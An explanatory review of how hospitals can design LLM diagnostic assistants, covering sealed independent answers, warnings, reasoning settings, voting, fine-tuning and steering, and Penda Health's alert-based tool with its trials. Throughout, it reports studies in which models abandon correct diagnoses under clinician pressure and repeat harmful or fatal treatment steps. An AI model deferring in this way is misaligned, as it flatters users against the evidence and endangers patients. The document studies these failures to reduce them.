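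In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of general practice trainees in Germany, several said they already go first, forming their own view and then using an LLM to check it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Huang's five junior specialists might well have said the same, so such statements may not show whether an assistant persuades the trainee.

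### Suggestions during the consultation

An assistant that listens to the consultation can prompt the clinician to ask a missed question while the patient is still in the room. None of the other orders allows this, which matters because failing to ask relevant questions is a large part of the problem with inexperienced clinicians.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested such an assistant with 13 family physicians in Madrid. The physicians spoke to simulated patients voiced by an LLM in 260 consultations based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of these, the screen showed a running differential diagnosis along with suggested questions and examinations. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background without showing the physician its output.

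After statistical adjustment, the physician's final list of up to three diagnoses contained the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant visible, compared with 62.3% without it. The leading diagnosis was right 9.2 percentage points more often with the assistant, but this difference was not statistically significant. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the assistant.

Running the assistant in the background, hidden from some physicians, showed how often they made its mistakes anyway. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who couldn't. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), which suggests overreliance but doesn't prove it. Much apparent overreliance is shared error, since physicians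 often reached the assistant's wrong answer without seeing it.

The assistant helped mostly with hard cases. Accuracy rose by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter and fell by 7.7 points in the easiest, where an extra list of possibilities can only distract. But the researchers defined a hard case as one that physicians without help got wrong, so chance alone would make the gains in that quarter look larger. The physicians without AI also had no reference works or search engine, which makes the assistant look better by comparison. One of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

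There is little evidence that the suggested questions improved the information reaching the assistant. It was wrong almost as often when physicians could see its prompts (36% of consultations) as when they could not (39%). The assistant heard only the conversation, so a physician who pursued the wrong idea gave it answers about that idea, even without stating a diagnosis.

### The dilemma for an inexperienced clinician

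Letting the assistant go first keeps its list free of the trainee's guess, and Lopez and colleagues recommend it for models that conform easily. But the trainee then never has to think of a diagnosis unaided. Agreeing with a plausible list is a different skill from producing one, and if the list omits the dangerous condition, the trainee has no opinion of their own to compare it with. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, cite early evidence from education that students learn less when they use AI as a crutch, along with work suggesting that AI helps more when people attempt the problem first.

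Going first gives clinicians practice, but it can expose the assistant to their wrong answers, as in Everett's transcripts. Inexperienced clinicians have the most to gain from practice, but their wrong answers are also the most important to keep from the assistant.

The dilemma disappears once the hospital separates writing an answer from sending it. The trainee can commit to a diagnosis that the software stores and doesn't pass on:

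1. The trainee enters the findings and completes the intake check.
2. The software sends only the findings to the assistant, stores its list and keeps it hidden.
3. The trainee enters up to three diagnoses, the next steps and a level of confidence.
4. The software locks both answers and shows them side by side.
5. The trainee writes a final answer.

Some physicians in Everett's trial did something like this by accident. Six of the 43 who were supposed to share their answers didn't always follow the instructions, for example by pasting in only the vignette. They were too few to show whether it helped.

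The software must keep the clinician's opinion out of the text the model receives, because Everett's assistant was still influenced by the opinion when instructed to ignore it. This is difficult when the assistant can read the patient's record. The triage nurse may have written "?heart attack", and the resident may have saved a note with an assessment at the bottom, or requested a blood test with the suspected diagnosis as the reason. The software should leave out those fields when it requests the first list of diagnoses. It should also start a new conversation for each patient, and for each clinician who wants an independent opinion on the same patient.

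In Everett's trial, answering before the assistant added about a minute and a half per case among physicians who followed the instructions. This delay is acceptable for most patients but not for one who is collapsing, so the trainee should be able to skip the step and see the assistant's list at once. The hospital can count how often trainees skip it, in case this becomes a habit.

#### How well sealed answers work

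In the largest comparison, Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, all yes-or-no decisions. Four of the datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on spotting lesions during colonoscopy. The rest included fake videos and hotel reviews.

One study compared ordinary AI advice with a rule under which a person and the AI each decide alone. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The rule was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The gain was 8 points among the weakest third of decision-makers and 1.9 among the strongest third.

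The explanation lies in what people do when the AI contradicts them:

| When the person and the AI disagree | Person who receives the AI's advice | Second person, who hasn't seen it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: sides with the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: sides against the AI | 80% | 47% |

People who had already made up their minds mostly kept their answer whichever side was right. This is bad when the AI is right and good when it is wrong, so the tie-break rule pays only if the AI is right often enough. Berger and colleagues estimate that it gained 10.4 points over advice when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong. If those figures held at other levels of accuracy, and the AI were right in a share p of cases, the net gain would be

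10.4p − 11.9(1 − p)

which is positive when p is above about 53%. The AIs in these datasets were right 77% of the time. A current LLM with a full history does better than that, but in Auger and Scott's simulation accuracy on several dangerous conditions fell to 50% or lower when most of the history was missing. For those patients the rule might do worse than ordinary advice.

The comparison is also a little unfair to advice. The tie-break rule calls in a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, while the clinician who gets advice works alone throughout, so some of the gain comes from the extra person and not from the seal. The choice of that person matters a great deal. When the tie-breaker came from the weakest third, the rule did slightly worse than advice, which is a reason not to ask another trainee. (Using disagreement to decide when a senior doctor should look at a case is a separate question,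 taken up later.)

Diagnosis produces a list of possible conditions rather than a yes-or-no answer, so the clinician's and the assistant's lists can share four conditions and differ on the one that would kill the patient. A hospital has to define for itself what counts as disagreement. A sensible definition would include any dangerous condition that appears on only one list, even if both lists put the same diagnosis first.

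### Comparing the answers without losing the independence

Showing two lists side by side is safe, but the risk returns when the model receives the clinician's answer to discuss the differences, because the clinician's opinion can then influence everything the model writes.

The synthesis in Everett's system labelled each diagnosis as coming from the clinician, the AI or both. When the clinician had gone first, "both" could mean that the two had reached the same diagnosis separately, or that the assistant had copied it, and the label looked the same either way. With sealed lists the label is accurate. But the commentary beside it may still be too kind to the clinician's idea, and the discussion that follows can undo the assistant's original answer altogether. GPT-4o almost always gave way in Lopez and colleagues' argument test, and having reached its diagnosis independently would not have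 protected it. (Everett's assistant also left out the synthesis entirely in 10% of the cases where the clinician went first.)

To limit this, a hospital should keep the original lists on the screen, unchanged, throughout the conversation, so that the resident can see if dissection was first and later disappeared. Ordinary software can compare the lists, with a separate LLM request used only to match terms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" where needed. If the hospital wants a critique, it can send the model two lists marked A and B without revealing which is the clinician's. Fang and colleagues found that models defer more to suggestions attributed to a clinician, so hiding the source should help, although nobody appears to have tested this with sealed lists. The model may also recognise its own list from the style.

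In the dissection case, suppose the intake check has worked and the note contains the tearing pain and both blood pressures. The resident's sealed answer is a heart attack, then a strained muscle. The assistant, which has not received this answer, puts dissection first. The resident can now see that the two lists differ on a condition that could kill the patient. If the assistant had received the resident's answer, it might have moved heart attack to the top. The resident may still reject dissection, as most people in Berger's data rejected correct advice that contradicted them, but will at least have seen it suggested.

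If the resident had left out the tearing pain and the left arm, and nothing had caught the omission, both sealed lists would probably put heart attack first. That agreement would be very weak evidence for the diagnosis, but a resident who knows that the assistant answered independently may find it more convincing than if the assistant had openly repeated the resident's answer.

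## Setting up the assistant to question its user

Sealing the first answers keeps the clinician's opinion out of the assistant's list, but the assistant still receives that opinion if the clinician then discusses the case with it. Many hospitals will also use assistants that don't seal answers. Hospitals can rarely retrain a commercial model, but they can change its instructions, how much reasoning it does before answering, and how many answers it produces for each case.

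### Warning the model about its user

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions*, a version of the study described earlier, tried three warnings on GPT-4o, the model that flawed reasoning had harmed most:

- A changed system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). It described the user as an "inexperienced clinician that is highly prone to making mistakes".
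- A statement of uncertainty in front of the clinician's diagnoses and next steps. In it, the clinician admits to low confidence and possible errors, and asks the model for an independent analysis.
- Both together.

| GPT-4o | No warning | Statement of uncertainty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list after flawed reasoning | 26.8% | 42.1% | 42.6% |
| Right diagnosis first after flawed reasoning | 10.3% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
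| Right diagnosis on the list after expert reasoning | 91.7% | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Right diagnosis first after expert reasoning | 36.3% | 33.5% | 33.6% |
| Gave up a right diagnosis for a plausible wrong one, argued with reasons | 97.0% | 85.4% | 75.7% |
| The same, asserted without reasons | 64.5% | 29.4% | 15.8% |
| Gave up a right diagnosis for a weak one, argued with reasons | 78.5% | 55.5% | 45.7% |

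The statement of uncertainty recovered 15.3 of the 29.8 points that GPT-4o had lost to flawed reasoning. The system prompt alone helped less, mainly by reducing harmful next steps. Even with both warnings, GPT-4o abandoned the right diagnosis three times in four when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one.

The warnings had a larger effect on harmful steps. These are the shares of the clinician's harmful steps that GPT-4o repeated at least once in 20 answers, with the results for the three warnings averaged:

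| Severity of the step | No warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.8% | 17.0% |
| Moderate | 87.9% | 32.0% |
| Severe | 90.2% | 36.6% |
| Death | 77.8% | 33.3% |

Even after a warning, GPT-4o repeated about twice as large a share of the severe and fatal steps as of the mild ones, the opposite of what safety requires. The warnings still made it less likely to repeat the 27 potentially fatal steps. The number it repeated at least once fell from 21 to nine, and the number it repeated in most answers fell from eight to one. Based on these counts, the chance that a single answer would repeat a given fatal step was 19 to 54% before the warning and 4 to 19% after it.

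An example in the supplement raises a doubt about these results. It is meant to show flawed reasoning with the statement of uncertainty, but it includes the correct diagnosis (pernicious anaemia) and the expert's tests, which the flawed version was supposed to leave out. If the researchers had run the test that way, any improvement due to the better note would have been wrongly attributed to the statement. The example is probably a copying error in the table, because GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in only 42% of answers in this condition, compared with about 91% when it received expert reasoning with the same statement.

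The statement admits doubt, and it also repeats the system prompt's request for independent analysis, this time right next to the opinion the model is supposed to set aside. This experiment doesn't show whether the admission or the repetition produced the effect, so a hospital that shortens the statement should test it again.

It is also unclear how much newer models would gain. The methods section of this version names GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as the models for the prompting test, but the paper reports results for GPT-4o. The three newer models have less to recover, because the clinician's flawed reasoning lowered their scores by only 3.0 to 10.4 points when their own reasoning was set to low or off. A warning that recovered half of that loss would raise their scores by about 5 points at most.

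### Whether to leave the warning on

Lopez and colleagues suggest that the interface ask clinicians to flag their uncertainty and then add the flag to the model's input. This works only if clinicians know when to be uncertain. In the dissection case, the resident is sure that the back pain is muscular, so he or she would not flag it. If trainees flagged a third of their wrong opinions, the statement of uncertainty could recover only a third of the points it recovered in the test.

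Software can add the warning every time instead. The cost is that the model also discounts clinicians who are right. Call the share of wrong opinions w. Using the GPT-4o figures, and treating every opinion as either like the expert's or like the flawed one, the warning changes the share of answers with the right diagnosis on the list by

15.3w − 0.9(1 − w) points

and the share with the right diagnosis first by

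5.3w − 2.8(1 − w) points

The warning would put the right diagnosis on more lists if more than about 6% of opinions were wrong, but at the top of more lists only if more than about 35% were wrong. At the 27% error rate of the real clinicians' submissions, it would raise the share of lists that include the right diagnosis by 3.5 percentage points and lower the share that rank it first by 0.6 points.

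For a condition like dissection, getting onto the list matters more, since a resident who sees it there can still order the scan. That favours leaving the warning on by default, for consultants as well as trainees, because a job title doesn't reveal who has seen this kind of case before. Clinicians could still add doubts of their own, but the software shouldn't treat an empty box as confidence. (A colleague who heard "I may be wrong" before every case would soon stop listening. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no such history, so the warning shouldn't wear off.)

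The tested system prompt replaced "clinician" with "inexperienced clinician" throughout, including in the labels that show who proposed each diagnosis. A consultant would see "inexperienced clinician" next to their own ideas and would probably ask for the feature to be switched off. The statement of uncertainty attributes doubt to a doctor who may be confident. A neutral sentence telling the model that the opinion below is unverified and may contain errors would avoid both problems, but Lopez and colleagues did not test this wording.

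### More reasoning before the answer

The supplement to Lopez and colleagues' paper gives enough detail to work out how many points flawed reasoning cost each model at each reasoning setting:

| Points lost to flawed reasoning | No reasoning | Least reasoning tested | Most reasoning tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.4 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
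| Gemini 3 Flash | Not tested | 3.0 | 0.1 |

A lot of reasoning generally helps, but a little can be worse than none. Both Claude models lost more points with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than with no extra reasoning. Sonnet did best with 16,000 tokens, losing 1.6 points, and slightly worse with 32,000. The differences between neighbouring settings are small and could partly be due to chance.

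Reasoning had a less consistent effect on harmful steps. Echoing was measured as the increase in the average share of the clinician's harmful steps in each answer. Reasoning lowered this figure from 15.5% to between 4.5% and 6.5% for GPT-5, but the researchers found no reliable pattern across the other model families. Even with high reasoning, GPT-5 repeated seven of the 27 potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 answers, so this setting can't be the only protection against them.

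Reasoning can also make a model harder to correct. In tests by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-5's corrigibility was 86.4% without reasoning and between 26.3 and 27.5% at every setting with reasoning. They describe corrigibility as falling as reasoning increases, but going beyond the lowest reasoning setting made little difference. The supplement lists a different version of the model for the setting without reasoning, so the drop may have as much to do with how OpenAI trained the two versions as with reasoning itself.

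A hospital that uses GPT-5 with minimal reasoning could therefore raise the setting to high with almost no further loss of corrigibility, and the loss from flawed reasoning would fall from 5.5 points to 1.7. A hospital moving from the version without reasoning would lose much more corrigibility. Lopez and colleagues advise clinicians to treat such a model as a separate second opinion and not to expect a productive argument with it.

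Other tests disagree about whether reasoning helps a model resist a user's wrong suggestion. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, found that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, kept its correct diagnoses under pressure much better than DeepSeek-V3.2. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning raised accuracy on ordinary medical questions but could make sycophancy worse, because the model used the reasoning to justify the user's wrong suggestion. These findings can both be true, for different models. A model that starts reasoning from "the clinician suspects a heart attack" might test that idea or defend it, so a hospital should rerun its steering test at the exact setting it plans to use.

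### Asking 20 times and taking a vote

A model that repeats a harmful step in one answer often leaves it out of another. A hospital can therefore run the same case several times and keep only the next steps that appear in most of the answers. With 20 runs, a step must appear in at least 11, so the software drops the resident's blood thinner if it appears in seven answers but keeps it if it appears in 13.

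Lopez and colleagues report that this rule cut the harmful steps in the death category from 32.1% to 5.3%, a reduction of 83.5%. But the 32.1% counts steps that appeared in any of 20 answers, while the 5.3% counts only those that appeared in most of them. Clinicians don't read 20 answers, so the fair comparison is between the 5.3% and the rate in a single answer.

Suppose a clinician proposes five harmful steps, and they appear in 13, seven, three, one and none of the 20 answers. On the published measure, four of the five got through before the vote and one afterwards, a 75% reduction. But a single answer contains on average

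(13 + 7 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 20 = 1.2 harmful steps

and the combined answer contains one. The real reduction is 17%.

The calculation used earlier for fatal steps gives limits for every level of severity:

| Severity of the step | In at least one of 20 answers | In a single answer | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 14 to 40% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 14 to 39% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 7 to 25% | 9.7% |
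| Death | 32.1% | 4 to 19% | 5.3% |

The vote removes about 72% of the fatal steps found in a single answer at best, and adds a few at worst, because it makes likely steps more likely and unlikely steps less likely. A step with a 35% chance of appearing in any one answer has about a 5% chance of being kept after a vote among 20 answers, but a step with a 65% chance is kept 88% of the time. The vote therefore helps least where it is most needed, with GPT-4o and Llama, which repeat harmful steps most consistently.

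Combining a vote with a warning looks more promising. After the warning, only one of the 27 fatal steps still appeared in most of GPT-4o's answers, so a vote would have removed the other 26. This is inferred from the published counts and assumes that new runs would give similar results.

#### What the vote throws away

When the researchers applied the same rule to 214 helpful steps that experts had proposed, the models kept 73.1% on average. Another 20.5% appeared too rarely to be kept, and the remaining 6.4% never appeared. By the same reasoning as before, a single answer would have contained between 41% and 83% of the helpful steps, so the vote may keep at least as many as a single answer would.

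The result covers helpful steps that the clinician had already suggested, but a resident who has missed a dissection needs a step that nobody suggested. Suppose the resident's mistaken diagnosis of a heart attack influences the model, and CT angiography appears in only eight of 20 answers. The vote drops it, along with any other good idea that the mistake has made less likely, and the resident never learns that some answers included the right scan.

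It would be safer to vote on treatments but not on dangerous diagnoses or the tests that reveal them. The software could instead keep any of these diagnoses or tests that appear in at least two of the 20 answers. If the model lists dissection in only one answer in five on average, the diagnosis would still have a 93% chance of reaching the resident. The lists would be longer, and the extra scans would have their own drawbacks.

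A live system also has to recognise that "start heparin" and "begin anticoagulation" are the same step before it can count them. Lopez and colleagues had an easier task because they checked for steps already on a list.

#### Money and time

At the prices the researchers recorded in January 2026, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An answer that uses 3,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output, with the reasoning counted as output, would cost

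3,000 × $1.25 / 1,000,000 + 5,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = 5.4 cents

Twenty of them cost $1.08, and 20 from Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.80. That is little compared with the price of a CT scan but noticeable across hundreds of patients a day. The answers can be generated in parallel, so the clinician waits for the slowest one and then for the software to combine them all. Five runs are cheaper but filter less, because a step with a 35% chance of appearing in one answer appears in a majority of five answers 24% of the time.

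Switching models may be better value than using any of these settings. GPT-4o cost $4.28 per million tokens, averaged over input and output, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning cost $4.67. Flawed reasoning did not lower Gemini's performance, but Gemini repeated fewer of the experts' helpful steps.

### Training models to hold their ground

Lopez and colleagues argue that the better remedy is training, since developers tune these models to please consumers. Xiao and colleagues tried it. They began with medical questions that a model could answer correctly, then pressed it over three turns to change its answer without giving it any new evidence. The 800 test questions came from four existing sets, and the pressure took four forms. These are the shares of GPT-4o's initially correct answers that were wrong by the third turn:

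| Kind of pressure | Wrong by the third turn |
|---|---|
| Repeated requests to check the answer | 16.2% |
| A claim that a wrong answer is the safer choice | 58.1% |
| A plausible but false physiological argument | 63.1% |
| Disagreement from a "Chief of Medicine" | 96.2% |

Xiao and colleagues tested two defences: a system prompt with a code of conduct that puts evidence above deference, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, here other models' reasoning as they resist pressure. They report that fine-tuning nearly eliminated changes of answer. General medical training helped much less, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, resisted pressure better than Llama 3.1 but still poorly.

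The near-perfect result should be discounted somewhat. The training questions came from the same four sets as the test questions, although none appeared in both. The researchers also kept only questions on which three leading models agreed about the answer and the reasoning. Holding on to such an obvious answer is easier than defending a diagnosis of dissection against a resident when half the history is missing.

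A model that never changed its answer would get full marks on this test. Xiao and colleagues therefore add a second test, in which the model starts with a wrong answer and receives valid evidence against it. A hospital that is offered a model trained to resist pressure should ask for both results, because this kind of training can go too far. After Chen and colleagues trained models to reject illogical requests, the models began to refuse some valid ones.

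*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tries to avoid that by intervening only when necessary. The method adjusts the model's internal signals while it writes, without retraining it. The researchers compare those signals in pairs of contrasting clinical examples to find a direction associated with giving in to the user. At each turn, a separate check called the gate determines whether to push the model the other way. Their 4-billion-parameter model gave in to pressure in 570 of 600 conversations without steering, but with steering it resisted about as well as models with more than 100 billion parameters.

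That is a big improvement on 95%, though a model's size is a poor guide to its resistance. In Xiao and colleagues' test, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters did substantially better than one with 30 billion. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital could try it with an open model run on its own computers but not with a commercial service.

The assistant's instructions are still the easiest thing for most hospitals to change, and *MedPRESS* (2026) offers a careful way to compare them. All of its prompts describe an independent medical thinker who values honesty and safety, and half also explicitly tell the model to trust its own medical knowledge. The benchmark records the turn at which repeated pressure from a patient first changes the model's answer. A hospital can use the same design with a trainee in place of the patient, and add cases in which the trainee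 is right. If an instruction delays the change equally whether the trainee is right or wrong, it has made the assistant more resistant to pressure but no better at recognizing when the trainee is right.

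## Designing alerts and confidence signals

A diagnostic assistant can let the clinician think first, then check what they have written and show an alert if something looks wrong, instead of offering its own list of diagnoses. But if too many alerts are trivial or mistaken, clinicians develop alert fatigue and start to dismiss all of them, including the important ones.

The best evidence on such alerts comes from Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o and runs inside the clinics' electronic record. Two studies of the tool together covered nearly 50,000 visits.

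### How AI Consult works

The first version, which *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes, did nothing until the clinician pressed a button and chose one of four requests. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda then rebuilt it to run automatically:

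1. The clinician fills in the record as usual. Each time the clinician leaves an important field (the complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications), the record system sends the model everything entered so far.
2. The model checks the entry against instructions that include Kenyan guidelines, the resources available at Penda, and examples of minor and serious problems.
3. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
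4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician changes the entry or leaves it alone. After a change, the model checks again.

The first checks usually run before the clinician has entered a diagnosis, so the record contains less opinion that could steer the model. Later checks also include the diagnosis and treatment plan, which may steer it more. GPT-4o was one of the most easily steered models in Lopez and colleagues' tests.

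The users in the Penda studies are mostly clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and a year of supervised practice and often have no senior colleague to ask. They can still be experienced. An officer who has treated malaria for ten years has more experience with it than most American doctors, but may never have seen an aortic dissection. The studies therefore show how alerts work for clinicians with short training and little backup, and provide less evidence about novices.

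### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

| Kind of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool |
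|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Investigations | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures for the reductions and for the number of visits needed to avert one error. The raters found a treatment error in about half of the visits even when clinicians had the tool.

Those ratings depend on what the clinicians wrote. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, so some of the improvement may be in the records and not in the care. When two raters reviewed the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. In follow-up calls, which most patients didn't answer, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't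 feeling better. The difference was not significant.

The tool did much less in its first month. Treatment errors fell by 4.3% and diagnostic errors by 6.4%, and neither reduction was distinguishable from zero. At the start, 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. (Penda ran the tool in "shadow mode" for them, recording its alerts without showing them.)

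Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians individually, and sent each of them their rate of unresolved red alerts alongside their colleagues' rates. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The model was the same throughout, so most of the benefit depended on getting clinicians to see and act on the alerts. The study can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the technical repairs.

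### The randomized trial

A trial that began a few days after the first study ended tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

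Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The raw and adjusted figures point in different directions, probably because the two groups of patients came from different clinics. The researchers randomized officers, and the officers in each group saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. The Pipeline clinic supplied 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while Zimmerman supplied 401 and 1,088. An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse a result:

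| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, milder illness | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B, more serious illness | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 75 of 4,500 (1.7%) | 84 of 4,500 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic but looks worse overall because more of its patients come from the clinic that treats sicker people. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion.

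The adjusted figure is therefore better, though still not very reliable. The trial recorded 196 failures, an average of 12 per clinic. Kawangware had only 24 patients without the tool, and a 2% failure rate would produce about half a failure among them, which is too few for a useful comparison. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical method pulls estimates from small clinics towards the overall average, so these are not 14 independent confirmations.

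Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. Their estimate of the tool's effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit and no benefit are both quite possible. Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to compare, affecting 17 patients without the tool and 14 with it. The researchers cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these outcomes.

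The University of Birmingham announced the trial as *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. This headline fits the secondary results. Officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis they recorded, and treatment plans improved by a similar amount. But officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so a note may sometimes have improved without any change in what the officer did for the patient. Antibiotic and malaria prescribing did not differ significantly between the groups.

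### Good advice that officers didn't follow

The trial's expert panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. The panel rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. It then judged whether the officer had been right to follow the advice or not.

The paper's flow chart gives counts for each combination, and they fit the published totals in only one way:

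| What the officer did | Number of alerts | Decisions that the panel thought justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed part of it | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The panel thought 716 of the 1,000 decisions (71.6%) were unjustified. In 701 of those, the officer had followed only part of the advice or none of it, and in the other 15 the officer had followed it completely. Underreliance on these alerts was therefore a bigger problem than overreliance.

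The size of the difference is harder to determine. An officer who carried out four of five suggestions and skipped a minor one counts as having followed part of the advice, and the panel may have been strict about such cases. The panel also worked from records, which may have left out things the officer knew, such as whether the patient could pay for a test. In the 2025 study, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to act on the alerts, which may have reduced uptake.

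The review also doesn't measure overreliance on a missing alert. Its sample was 1,000 red alerts, so it excludes cases where an officer made a mistake, got a green tick and carried on.

Judgements of safety depend on who makes them. Penda's own quality team audited 100 outputs from the first version of AI Consult and found none unsafe among the 99 it could assess. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a later review of 1,469 records from the same clinics, found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. If that had been the true rate during Penda's audit, the chance of finding no unsafe outputs would have been about one in 3,000. The tool may have changed, but more likely the two groups of reviewers had different standards. A hospital that audits its own assistant should have outsiders rate some of the same outputs.

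### What the tool can't see in a note

AI Consult reads what the clinician enters. In three of the 12 patient safety reports during the 2025 study, the tool could not have changed the outcome because the clinician had not entered a necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete. In another case, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the tool, running in shadow mode, generated several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see.

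Software can detect some omissions. Penda made missing vital signs (such as temperature and blood pressure) a reason for a red alert. It tried the same for missing parts of the history, but this produced too many alerts. Acting on all of them would have required much longer notes than its clinicians could write, so Penda settled on a more lenient threshold. But the resident in the dissection case leaves out this kind of detail. The note contains a blood pressure, so the vital signs look complete, and it doesn't mention tearing pain or the left arm. A diagnosis of heart attack and treatment with a blood thinner fit the note well, so the software may show a green tick.

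The colours in the 2025 study give some idea of how far to trust one. Korom and colleagues compared the final colour for each part of a visit with the physicians' ratings:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with an error in the investigations | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 29.4% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 32.5% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 30.7% | 33.6% |

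The colours distinguish better diagnoses and treatments from worse ones, though a fifth of the green diagnoses still contained an error. They don't distinguish good choices of tests from bad ones, and for a man with a dissection, choosing the right test matters most. Some of these errors reflect disagreement among the raters, but a green tick still isn't evidence that the clinician ordered the right scan.

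Penda added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. A message such as "check finished, no problem found in the note" would also end the wait, with less risk that an inexperienced clinician will mistake it for approval.

### Warning clinicians about the assistant

AI Consult's colours rate the clinician's work, but a colour can also rate the assistant's answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that used a colour this way. A nudge changes how a choice appears to influence people without removing any option. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors.

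Half of the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw two cues. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other was a confidence figure with a traffic light for the particular case. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

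- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green required an average of 100%, so all three models had to be completely confident.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues are one of the few tested ways to reduce the harm from wrong advice. In the group's first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong advice had lowered scores by 14 points.

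The result averages scores across sound and flawed advice, so it can't show where the gain came from. If the cues helped only on the three vignettes with errors, they raised scores there by about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points on those and a loss of 5 on the others would give nearly the same average, and the loss would mean that the cues had made physicians less likely to follow good advice. Since everyone in the treatment group saw both cues, the trial also can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light.

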